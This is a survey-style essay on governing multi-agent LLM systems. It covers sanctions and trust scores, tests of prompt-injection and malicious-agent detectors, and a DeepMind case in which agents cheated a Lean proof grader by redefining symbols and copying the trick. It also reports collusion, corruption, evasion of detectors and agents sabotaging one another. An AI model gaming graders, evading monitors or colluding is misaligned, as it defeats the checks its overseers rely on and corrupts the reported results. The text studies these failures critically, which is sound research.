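The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because the notices also included advice to diversify and feedback on how firms were doing, and no regime had notices without fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the sanction settings in earlier trial runs, but they don't describe tuning the prohibition in a similar way.

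It is also unclear how much harm the sanctions prevented, because the tier measures the same patterns that trigger the Oracle. A firm can spread its output to lower its score without making buyers better off. The profits are another reason for caution, because the ungoverned total of $79,829 equals only about 28 rounds at the competitive rate of about $2,889 a round for both firms. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the supposed colluders earned little more than half of what they would have earned by competing. They may have specialised but produced too much to keep prices high.

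### An honest firm could look guilty

All the firms were instructed to maximise profit, and none was designed to be honest, so the results can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, an honest burden or a burden ratio. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, but they don't report how often false alarms occurred.

An honest firm could look suspicious because of its rival's behaviour. Suppose Firm 2 stops making product A and makes 60 units of B. Without colluding, Firm 1 now earns the most by making 60 units of A and 20 of B. It then has the whole market for A, and its specialisation is 83% above the competitive level, which is enough for tier 3. Replacing Firm 1 with a program that always independently chooses its most profitable output would show how often the Controller fines an innocent firm.

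### Corruption under different government structures

An operator can also change the structure all agents work in instead of sanctioning individuals. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had language-model agents play government bodies such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. Their "communist" template concentrated authority in a small executive and a planning agency. The "socialist" one had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a labour council, and the "federal" one separated the executive, legislature and courts. The labels refer to simulated sets of roles, not real countries.

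Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, searched the transcripts for abuses of power. A run counted as a governance failure if Gemini rated at least one passage as serious enough, with enough confidence. Across GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, governance failures occurred in 4 of 20 socialist runs (20%), 11 of 18 communist runs (61%) and 17 of 22 federal runs (77%). GPT-5 Mini's failures were broadly similar in an extra test that removed the political labels from the prompts.

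The individual results are less certain because each combination of model and template had only 8 to 12 runs. For example, GPT-5 Mini's 30% failure rate under the socialist template has a 95% interval of 7% to 65%. Four small Qwen models failed in most runs under every template. The 4-billion-parameter version produced severe corruption in every run, which Vedanta and Kumaraguru attribute to its greater capability. That explanation is doubtful because the larger 9-billion version produced severe corruption in only half of the socialist runs.

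The templates also differed in much more than oversight. The federal government had 28 agents and the socialist one 23, with different roles and economic backgrounds. One bad passage was enough for failure, so a government that produced more text had more chances to fail. Vedanta and Kumaraguru say that light safeguards, such as a short charter against bribes and collusion, helped in some settings, but their table of safeguard comparisons lists every test as not run.

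The study therefore suggests that a system's structure matters for some models, but it doesn't show which rule caused the difference. It also can't show which agents each rule burdened, because it didn't designate agents as honest or corrupt and it scored whole runs rather than individual agents.

### A trust score that offenders can dilute

*Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) puts a program between the agents and the outside world that checks every proposed action against written rules. In blocking mode, it stops any action that breaks a mandatory rule. In warning mode, it lets the action through and records the violation. In escalating mode, its response depends on the agent's history, so a trusted agent gets a warning for a first minor offence and a repeat offender is treated more harshly.

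The history takes the form of a *trust factor*:

trust = 1 − (α*C* + β*W* + γ*M* + δ*S*) ÷ (*N* + ε)

Here *C* counts violations of mandatory rules, *W* counts violations that trigger warnings, and *M* counts departures from recommended practice. *S* is the total severity of all violations, with recent ones counting more, and *N* is the number of actions. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For trading, Gaurav and colleagues recommend weights of α = 0.9, β = 0.4, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.6.

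Suppose an agent has proposed 20 trades. The 15th broke a rule against overtrading (severity 0.5), and the 20th broke the position-size limit (severity 0.9). If severity fades by 10% with each action, *S* is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9, or about 1.2. The total penalty is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.02, and the agent's trust is 1 − 2.02 ÷ 20 = 0.90.

After 80 harmless trades, *S* is close to zero and the agent's trust rises to 0.99. The agent can get higher trust by whitewashing (returning under a new name) than by reforming, because an agent with no history has a trust of 1.

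Harmless trades can also hide persistent misconduct. Over a long history, *S* has almost no effect because it stays bounded while *N* grows. An agent that breaks a mandatory rule in three out of four trades would then have a trust score of about 0.33. Gaurav and colleagues suggest escalating high-risk cases when trust falls below 0.3, so this agent's cases would not be escalated.

The main text of *Governance-as-a-Service* gives a different formula, in which the severity sum is not divided by *N*. With that formula, a recent serious offence would keep its full effect, but harmless actions would still dilute the violation counts. The main text and appendix also differ on mandatory rules. In the main text, breaking one always leads to a block, while a table in the appendix prescribes only a warning for highly trusted agents. Under the table's rule, an agent could build up a good record and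 then make one very large forbidden trade.

Scoring only a fixed number of recent actions would limit the dilution. Starting newcomers with low trust would discourage whitewashing, but honest newcomers would also have to earn trust.

Gaurav and colleagues tested the system with agents running on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The trading results were:

| Test regime | Trades allowed | Trades blocked | Mean trust |
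|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | all | 0 | 0.727 |
| Governance | 9 | 33 | 0.673 |
| Governance with planted attackers | 7 | 693 | 0.639 |

The last regime also produced five warnings and five referrals to human reviewers.

The middle row covers agents that nobody had told to misbehave. The system blocked 33 of their 42 trades (79%), all because the positions were too large. These agents were presumably faulty rather than adversarial. Reducing each order to the permitted size would have enforced the same limit without cancelling the whole trade.

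Gaurav and colleagues do not separate the attackers' trades from those of ordinary agents, so it is unclear how many of the 693 blocks in the last row stopped attackers. When the attackers arrived, the share of blocked trades rose from 79% to about 98%, but mean trust fell by only 0.034.

In a second set of tests, teams of agents wrote essays on controversial topics. One essay (6.7%) met the standard under governance, and none did without it. Blocks rose from 12 to 30 out of 180 recorded decisions when Gaurav and colleagues introduced adversarial prompts. The reported trust scores for these tests range from 1.3 to 2.3, although the formula in the appendix cannot produce a score above 1.

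On individual actions, the system had a precision of 95% and a true-positive rate of 90%, compared with 78% and 70% for a keyword filter. It was less effective against deliberate evasion. Of 100 attempts with each of three techniques, between 35% and 50% got through. After Gaurav and colleagues patched the rules, 10% to 20% of the same attempts got through, but new attempts would probably succeed more often.

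### Ostracism and peer reporting

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) measured what happens to ordinary agents when cheats join them. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and barter for the other two. An agent can cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. After 50 rounds, Ng and Shen added four "trolls", scripted agents that always cheat. They then increased the number of trolls to eight after round 100 and 16 after round 150.

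Ng and Shen call the original 18 agents honest, but these agents are told in their prompts that they have no duty to cooperate and should maximise their own gain, so they are closer to opportunists. The table shows the average gain per original agent over 50 rounds.

| Control | No trolls | 16 trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and memory of past partners only | 318 | 283 |
| Mediation: a neutral program carries out the trade if both sides agree | 359 | 407 |
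| Ostracism: agents can cut trade links and request new ones | 339 | 336 |
| Governance graph: warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 256 |
| Peer reporting: formal complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 |
| Paid punishment: spend 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 189 | 160 |

With 16 trolls, the original agents gained 19% more under ostracism than with messages and memory alone. Ng and Shen also cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut links with cheats.

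The governance graph is adapted from the one in *Institutional AI*, so this experiment supplies some of the evidence on bystanders that the Cournot market lacked. The graph caused the original agents no net loss before the trolls arrived, and left them 13% better off with 16 trolls. The paper doesn't report which agents were fined. Either low production or too few completed trades could trigger a sanction, so an honest agent that couldn't find a trustworthy partner might have been fined.

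Peer reporting did badly even before trolls were introduced. A complaint cost 1 point to file and earned 3 if it succeeded, while a false or invalid one cost another 2. Filing was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 60%. The adjudicator could check a public record of trades. Ng and Shen say that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints. But agents were 35% worse off than with no system, and a system that nobody used should have left them about as well off.

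Their explanation for the result with paid punishment has the same problem. They argue that agents left others to pay for punishing cheats, but this would not make everyone 41% poorer. Perhaps the agents punished one another too much, or the extra options distracted them from trading.

The public reputation score may have failed because every newcomer, including trolls, started with the maximum score of 1. Each new score was 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest result, so a troll still had a score of 0.59 after cheating five times in a row.

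Ng and Shen ran each control only once, so small differences between them are weak evidence. They also replaced the scripted trolls in the mediation market with language models instructed to sabotage it. With the first version of the instructions, the original agents' gains rose by 14%.

Mediation performed best, and it is selective without detecting or punishing anyone. It charges no fee, and agents who use it give up only the chance to cheat. The strongest of six attacks on it reduced the original agents' gains by 13.3%. In it, trolls sent 1,099 private messages that cited real trades and added accusations nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades among the original agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Peer reporting would be vulnerable to the same tactic wherever reports include claims about motives.

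NYU Shanghai's project on abusive agents also aims to study how harmful behaviour spreads through networks of agents, but its public description reports no results.

### Sparing honest sellers from false complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, directly measured the sales that honest sellers lose. In their simulated market, language models write product listings and often invent features to beat competitors. Instructions to be honest worked poorly here too. Across four models and six wordings, 43% to 93% of the features sellers added were false when the prompt emphasized winning.

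The platform cannot check the features and sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues propose reducing a seller's reputation in each round by:

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* is the overall strength of the penalty. The platform does not penalize complaint rates up to τ. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%, so a typical honest seller incurs no penalty.

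With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation for the same excess complaints. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so report fewer of their lies. *Governance-as-a-Service* takes the opposite approach to penalties and treats trusted agents more leniently.

In Yang and colleagues' 30 simulated markets, honest sellers kept an average of 100% of their sales under this rule, 96% under three established methods of scoring complaints, 91% under a flat penalty, and 89% when the platform forgave no complaints.

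The forgiven level could still be too low for some honest sellers. A seller with only 20 buyers and a 5% rate of mistaken complaints has a 26% chance of receiving at least two, which would put it over the limit. A seller whose product is easy to misunderstand might exceed the limit regularly. The simulated complaints also come from customers, not from rivals trying to damage a competitor.

The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, but by itself it barely changed what the merchants wrote. They invented far fewer features only when, after their score had fallen, they received a short note asking them to reconsider anything that might have caused the fall. When the merchants also remembered this lesson, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A general note sent at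 the same times had no effect. Explaining in every round that lies would reduce reputation and sales did not work well either. Merchants often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false.

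## Tests of detectors that single out malicious agents

An operator who uses detection to control malicious agents has to score messages or agents for signs of an attack, work out which agent is at fault, and then block, isolate or repair something. Each step can fail even if the others work. Suppose an agent in a travel-planning team tells the others to send a customer's passport number to an unknown address. A detector may correctly score the message as dangerous, but the agent may only be repeating text that somebody planted on a hotel's web page. Expelling the agent would remove an honest participant and leave the page for the next agent to read.

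### Scoring messages

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes a monitoring agent that reads everything in a shared conversation. It reports to a coordinator, which can quarantine a sender or revoke its access. The experiment tests only detection.

The test used 500 attacks and 500 benign messages, all synthetic. The attacks included attempts to override an agent's instructions (*prompt injection*), extract private data, misuse tools and impersonate other agents. The benign messages were deliberately difficult and included quoted attacks, authorised data exports and discussions of security holes.

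The detector had three components. A language model rated the risk of each message, four text patterns matched typical attack phrases, and a behavioural check looked for bursts of messages, repeated probing and unusual lengths. When Gosmar and Dahl combined components, the detector raised a flag if any one of them did.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules alone | 26.0% | 10.0% |
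| Behavioural check alone | 5.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B alone | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B and behavioural check | 83.8% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B and rules | 83.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B and both | 83.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 8B alone | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B and both | 55.2% | 11.6% |

Adding the rules to Gemma made it worse. They caught no attacks that Gemma had missed, and they flagged 27 benign messages that it had cleared. Letting only the two most precise rules act on their own removed these extra false alarms. Qwen3 missed more attacks than Gemma, so the other components helped it catch 59 more, but they also added 47 false alarms.

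Much of Qwen3's weakness came from its thresholds. When Gosmar and Dahl chose lower thresholds on half of the messages and tested them on the other half, Qwen3's true-positive rate rose from 39.7% to 68.9% and its false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. At these thresholds, a flag from Qwen3 multiplies the odds of an attack by about 17, compared with about 9 for Gemma at its default thresholds on the same messages. A flag from Qwen3 would therefore be better evidence for a penalty, although Gemma still catches more attacks.

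Half of the test messages were attacks, and 88% of Gemma's flags were correct. If only 1% were attacks and Gemma's error rates stayed the same, about 7% of its flags would be correct. The actual figure could be higher, because ordinary messages are probably easier to recognize as harmless than the ones in this test.

A correct flag doesn't always identify a malicious agent either. The attacks include 100 "hallucinations", of which 70 are false or unsupported statements that a faulty but honest agent could also make. Correcting such statements makes sense, but expelling the sender for one could punish an honest mistake.

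Gemma was also poor at identifying the type of attack. It caught 44 of the 50 impersonation attempts but classified only 8 as impersonation, and labelled most of the others as prompt injection. The type of attack matters because the right response to impersonation may be to replace stolen credentials. If the coordinator instead quarantines the agent named on the message, it restricts the agent that was impersonated.

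### From messages to agents

An honest agent sends many messages, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. If the false-positive rate per message is *f* and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* messages is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Messages sent by an honest agent | Chance of a false alarm with Gemma (*f* = 11.4%) | With Qwen3 (*f* = 2.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2% |
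| 10 | 70% | 20% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 89% |

An operator that expelled agents after a single flag would soon lose nearly all its honest agents. To keep an honest agent's risk of expulsion to 5% over 100 messages, the operator would need a detector with a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per message, or 1 in 2,000.

False alarms tend to cluster, as repeat flags did in the marketplace. Gosmar and Dahl ran the behavioural check on 50 adversarial and 50 benign longer conversations. It flagged 40 of the adversarial ones and 25 of the benign ones. The 25 benign conversations it flagged were exactly those in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. The check doesn't read the content, so it could not distinguish legitimate repetition from probing.

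If false alarms were clustered as much as possible, 11.4% of honest agents would trigger all of them and the rest would trigger none. The share of honest agents flagged at least once would then stay at 11.4% no matter how many messages they sent.

### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

Many agents use a small detector to screen tool outputs, such as emails, calendar entries and database records, for planted instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) re-evaluated fifteen of these detectors in October 2026.

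Liu ran the correct sequences of tool calls from two collections of simulated agent tasks, without any planted text. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, while τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. The runs produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks, all harmless. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs.

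The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors at their default thresholds. "Ordinary text" is a mixture of emails, web pages and software documentation.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
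| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results on ordinary text could understate or overstate how often a detector would interfere with agents. ProtectAI v2 looks safe on ordinary text but would stop most agent tasks. Qualifire Sentinel flags nearly a fifth of ordinary text but almost no tool outputs. A detector's ranking on one set of agent tasks predicted its ranking on the other much better than its results on ordinary text did.

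The likely reason is that tool outputs don't look like prose. They are often short records with field names, or confirmations such as "Password updated". PIGuard gave such confirmations the highest possible risk score. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught almost as many injections as before. Another detector, Sheltron, has a setting for the source of the text, and changing it from "other" to "tool result" reduced its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

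Detection rates also depended on the form of the text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. Horizon-Labs, trained on agent-style inputs, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench at the same false-alarm rate. These rates are upper bounds because all the injections came from fixed templates, and an attacker who knew the detector could adapt.

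Liu's figures also allow a rough check of the independence assumption. AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs each, so if errors were independent, ProtectAI v2 would block about 71% of tasks and PIGuard about 70%. They actually blocked 69% and 60%. Part of the gap is due to variation in task length, which lowers the expected share of blocked tasks. The simple formula is a reasonable first estimate for these two detectors.

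A correct alarm can still stop an honest agent from finishing its task. If an attacker plants an instruction in a calendar entry, the alarm stops the agent that reads the entry, even though that agent has done nothing wrong. The attacker loses only one attempt. To make the control selective, the operator would have to trace the instruction to whoever wrote it.

### Attackers and the agents they infect

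Malicious agents are harder to identify when agents influence one another. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a team of language-model agents as a network in which each link carries messages from one agent to another. After every round of discussion, it uses a *graph neural network*, which learns from both the messages and the pattern of links, to estimate the probability that each agent is under attack. It then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so the others no longer receive their replies.

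This *graph pruning* often worked well. In a team of 65 agents, 12% gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds with the defence, compared with 51% without it. The detector had been trained on teams of only eight agents.

When agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced malicious tools, though, a larger share behaved badly with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts. In a chain, the share was 29% with the defence and 21% without. The cause is unclear, but isolating suspects may not be harmless. Wang and colleagues report that the detector usually recognised attackers with more than 75% accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure how many honest agents it cut off.

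By the time G-Safeguard finds an attacker, other agents may already have accepted its claims and begun to repeat them. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call these *infected agents* and define them as agents that the attacker doesn't control and that answered correctly at first but wrongly later. In their tests, stopping only the original attackers left more harm after three rounds than treating the infected agents as well.

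Suppose eight agents vote on an answer. Two are attackers, three are honest agents infected with the wrong answer, and three still have the right answer, so the wrong answer wins by five votes to three. Expelling the attackers produces a tie. Expelling the infected agents as well gives the right result but removes three honest agents. If the operator can expel the attackers and correct the infected agents, the right answer wins by six votes to none and the team keeps all its honest members.

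INFA-Guard estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It bases these estimates on the agent's latest reply, how that reply differs from the one before, and the average of its replies so far. It also uses the network, because an infection has to reach an agent through one of its neighbours. If an agent appears infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, INFA-Guard clears the agent only if it is more than two links from any suspected attacker and its probability of infection isn't rising quickly. Otherwise, it flags the most suspicious neighbour as the missed source, though that neighbour could be honest.

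INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. An agent suspected of being infected stays in the team, but a separate language model rewrites its reply to remove misleading content. An honest agent therefore loses much less if it is wrongly labeled as infected than if it is wrongly labeled as an attacker.

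Replacement is practical when one company owns the whole team. In a marketplace, the operator can't replace one company's agent with a copy of a competitor's, so it would have to suspend or expel the agent. Rewriting replies would also be contentious in a marketplace, because it changes what a seller's agent says to its customers.

### Comparing the remedies

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard and AgentXposed, the defence proposed in *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). AgentXposed uses structured questioning and a personality model from psychology to find agents that hide their intentions. It can then guide a suspect back to the team's task or expel it.

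The table shows results after three rounds for teams running on GPT-4o mini. The first figure in each cell is harm, the share of agents that behaved incorrectly or maliciously. The second is task success, the share of tasks in which the majority gave the right answer or resisted the attack.

| Remedy | Misleading claims, common-sense questions | Misleading claims, school maths | Malicious tools | False memories |
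|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 42% | 18% / 82% | 68% / 33% | 38% / 63% |
| Prune links (G-Safeguard) | 32% / 68% | 7% / 93% | 13% / 89% | 18% / 83% |
| Guide suspects (AgentXposed) | 55% / 47% | 27% / 75% | 49% / 53% | 27% / 75% |
| Expel suspects (AgentXposed) | 49% / 52% | 36% / 65% | 50% / 52% | 25% / 75% |
| Replace attackers, repair infected agents (INFA-Guard) | 23% / 77% | 7% / 93% | 2% / 98% | 6% / 97% |

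INFA-Guard did best or tied for best in every column. AgentXposed worked somewhat better with expulsion on common-sense questions and with guidance on maths. Both versions did worse than no defence on the maths test. Expelling honest agents that had the right answers would have this effect, but Zhou and colleagues don't report which agents AgentXposed expelled.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the remedies, because each defence also has its own detector. With a larger model, Qwen3-235B, harm on the common-sense questions was 79% without a defence, 77% when AgentXposed guided suspects and 78% when it expelled them. AgentXposed probably missed most of the attackers, in which case the choice of remedy hardly mattered. A fair comparison would give every remedy the same list of suspects. Zhou and colleagues came closest to this when they removed INFA-Guard's two remedies, which hurt its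 performance more than removing any other part.

Some of INFA-Guard's improvement may also come from a stronger model answering the questions, which is unrelated to security. GPT-4o rewrites the replies, with instructions to give the correct answer, and it is more capable than the GPT-4o mini agents. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen replies would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

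The harm measure has a similar weakness, because it counts an honest agent's ordinary mistake as a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues also tested the competing defences themselves, so independent replication would be useful.

Questioning agents requires generating a lot of text. AgentXposed's guard model wrote about twice as much text as the agents it protected, while INFA-Guard's wrote 9% as much. If AgentXposed has to question honest agents to find the malicious ones, this overhead is partly a blanket burden, even though expulsion is selective.

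*Who's the Mole?* acknowledges that its experiments kept each agent's role fixed. Changing roles would make it harder to judge an agent against a stable personality. An honest agent given a new role might then appear to be hiding something.

None of these three defences has a published false-positive rate for honest agents. Task success gives some idea of the harm to honest agents, but a team can reach the right answer even after losing several of them. Nobody can calculate a defence's burden ratio without knowing which agents it cut off, guided, expelled or repaired.

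### When behaviour is not enough

An allowed program and a forbidden one sometimes behave identically. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied this problem on company laptops in November 2026, looking for AI agents that employees were running without the IT department's approval. These agents are usually well intentioned, so the study concerns unauthorised use rather than malice, but its argument also applies to malicious agents.

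Canale and Soulis separate a program's behaviour from its identity. Behaviour includes which processes it starts and how often it connects to the internet. Identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs with the same behaviour but different identities are *behavioural twins*. For example, a script that contacts an AI model every five seconds and runs commands has a twin that contacts an ordinary software library on the same schedule and runs the same commands.

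A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same result for an honest agent and a malicious agent that behave identically. It either flags both, which raises a false alarm, or clears both and misses the malicious one. Better training can't solve this, because the data contains no information that distinguishes the two agents.

Canale and Soulis tested two behavioural rules on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless programs, including three twins. The simpler rule flagged any program that had a certain type of internet connection and ran commands. The other applied the same test only to programs running on common platforms such as Python. Both rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Their precision was 71% and 69%, but these percentages depend heavily on the mix of programs and would have been 91% and 90% without the twins.

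Canale and Soulis's own program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program contacts. It flagged none of the harmless programs and found each of the 12 agents in most of the five runs, although it found two in only three. This comparison favours Agent Detector, because Canale and Soulis had used some of the test cases to correct earlier versions. They also scanned for each agent within seconds of starting it, when the evidence was fresh.

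The evidence that identifies an agent can be missing or disappear. Agent Detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. It often recognises a service by the name in the computer's temporary record of internet addresses, but in one test these records expired within five minutes while the connections stayed open. In another case, 15 of 40 scans at random times found an agent that connected intermittently.

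Canale and Soulis argue that whether a program is authorised depends on its identity and the organisation's policy. Suppose two marketplace agents each copy a customer list to an outside server. One has the customer's permission to make a backup, and the other is stealing the data. If the detector observes no difference between them, it needs a record of who gave permission for what to tell them apart. Gosmar and Dahl's benign messages included authorised data exports for a similar reason.

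Permission records don't help when the thief hijacks an agent that is allowed to make backups, because the agent's identity is genuine. The operator would then have to check whether the permission covers that specific transfer to that server.

Richer behavioural data can sometimes separate programs that looked like twins. Canale and Soulis suggest using the timing of a model's responses, or the delay between a response and the next command. But for exact twins, a behaviour-only detector has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so any penalty based on it falls equally on the honest twin and the adversarial one and acts as a blanket control on the pair.

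## Case reports of agent groups that broke rules

Researchers chose the attackers in advance in the detector tests, but in two incidents in 2026, agents broke rules without being assigned to. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents running on the same model split into cheats, objectors and bystanders. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents in a security test attacked another company, and nearly all the agents with a clear opportunity to join the attack did.

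### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at DeepMind wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics. According to tbreak (2026), the agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions and randomly assigned mathematical specialities. They had to prove 71 conjectures, from easy exercises to open problems, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

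The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library of every proof that an automatic grader accepted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that each problem then locked permanently to the agent that had submitted first.

The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it. Only the grader enforced this, by looking for a few banned commands, comparing the fixed parts of each file with the original, and checking that Lean accepted the result. It did not check whether the theorem still had its original meaning.

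The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the statement trivially true without changing its text. It saved the trick in its memory for future runs. Other agents, browsing the library for good methods, found the false proofs, worked out why they passed, and copied them. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

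Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | refused to use it and tried to stop the others |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Overall, 14% of the agents cheated, but most agents never had the choice. Of the 38 that knew about the trick, 14 (37%) used it.

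### Why converts gave in and whistleblowers failed

According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the converts changed their minds after they saw false proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the warning was empty. One wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". They also saw cheats collect the remaining problems while honest work earned nothing. Some lost problems they were still working on to rivals that had put in a fraction of the effort. A convert called prover-nu tried to beat the cheats by mathematics alone before it gave up.

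The threatened penalty could not deter agents that saw no chance of being caught, and the first-come rule put honest agents at a disadvantage. The written prohibition alone was about as ineffective as the one in the Cournot market, where only enforced sanctions clearly reduced collusion.

The whistleblowers acted without instruction. Prover-beta audited the library, warned three other agents, demanded disqualifications and stopped working in protest. Prover-rho built a test file to confirm the flaw, declined to submit it, posted a public warning and quit. Prover-phi guessed that the exercise was an alignment test and asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents proposed repairs, including a check that each proof matched the original statement.

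None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. Agents that boycotted or quit only left more of the problems to the agents that cheated.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairing the grader would not be enough, because exploiters would find new flaws faster than anyone could fix them. They recommend giving agents ways to settle disputes, graduated sanctions and a say in the rules, as in the communities Ostrom studied. They also point out that other agents exposed the trick through the same channels that had spread it, so cutting communication would have prevented the audit too.

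The experiment supports the researchers' diagnosis better than their remedy, which they did not test. Agents reportedly split into cheats, converts and whistleblowers in independent runs too, but press accounts give percentages for only one set of groups. All the agents ran on the same model, and another model might produce fewer objectors or none.

### What four controls might have done

Nobody tried to control the agents during the run, so the comparison below is analysis, not an experimental result.

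| Control | Exploiters | Converts | Whistleblowers | Unaware solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for all | stop, but keep earlier false credit | may stop before they cheat | lose working time | lose working time |
| Removal of false proofs, with problems reopened | lose false credit | lose false credit and much of their reason to cheat | can compete again | can compete again |
| Suspension of exploiters | lose access | learn that the warning is real | face fewer cheats, but lost problems stay locked | face fewer cheats, but lost problems stay locked |
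| Enforced peer challenge | cannot keep credit for proofs that fail review | see cheating fail | gain a remedy, but spend time using it | may have to defend honest proofs |

Halting every agent would have done little harm in this setting, because the problems would still have been there afterwards. Ten minutes after the discovery, about 21 of the 34 problems would have remained if the cheating had proceeded at an even pace, and more if it had sped up as the trick spread. But unless the operator used the halt to fix the grader, it would only have postponed the cheating, because Prover-theta would still have had the trick in its memory.

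Removing the false proofs would have been the most selective control, because honest agents would have regained the problems they lost. It would also have removed the examples that taught other agents to cheat. The operator would have needed a reliable way to recognise false proofs, such as the check that some agents proposed. Building that check into the grader would have blocked the trick from the start, so removal is mainly useful when the operator discovers a flaw late.

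To suspend the cheats, the operator would have had to decide what counted as evidence. All 100 agents ran on the same model, so the model could not have been used to identify the cheats. A scan of agents' files for the trick would have wrongly flagged prover-rho, which had built a working copy only to confirm the flaw. Helpful bug reports would not have proved innocence either, because some agents that adopted the trick also suggested repairs. The safest rule would have been to suspend any agent that submitted a false proof. In principle, this could have caught all 14 cheats and none of the other 86 agents, but suspending prover-theta alone would have left its proofs in the library for others to copy.

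**An enforced peer challenge** would have let any agent freeze a suspicious proof until it was independently checked. Twenty-four agents were willing to object, so the false proofs would probably not have stood for long. A vote would have been less reliable than a check, because the 62 unaware agents had little reason to doubt a proof that the grader had accepted. The freeze would also have had to take effect immediately, because a person spending ten minutes on each of the 34 false proofs would have needed almost six hours to check them all.

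Cheats could have abused the challenges by disputing honest proofs. A fee for failed challenges might discourage this, although complaint fees did not make peer reporting work in Ng and Shen's barter market. An Anthropic experiment also gives a reason to let agents freeze a proof but not suspend its author. Agents with conflicting goals shared a codebase, tried to shut one another down and escalated to sabotage (Anderson, 2026, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

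### The attack on Hugging Face

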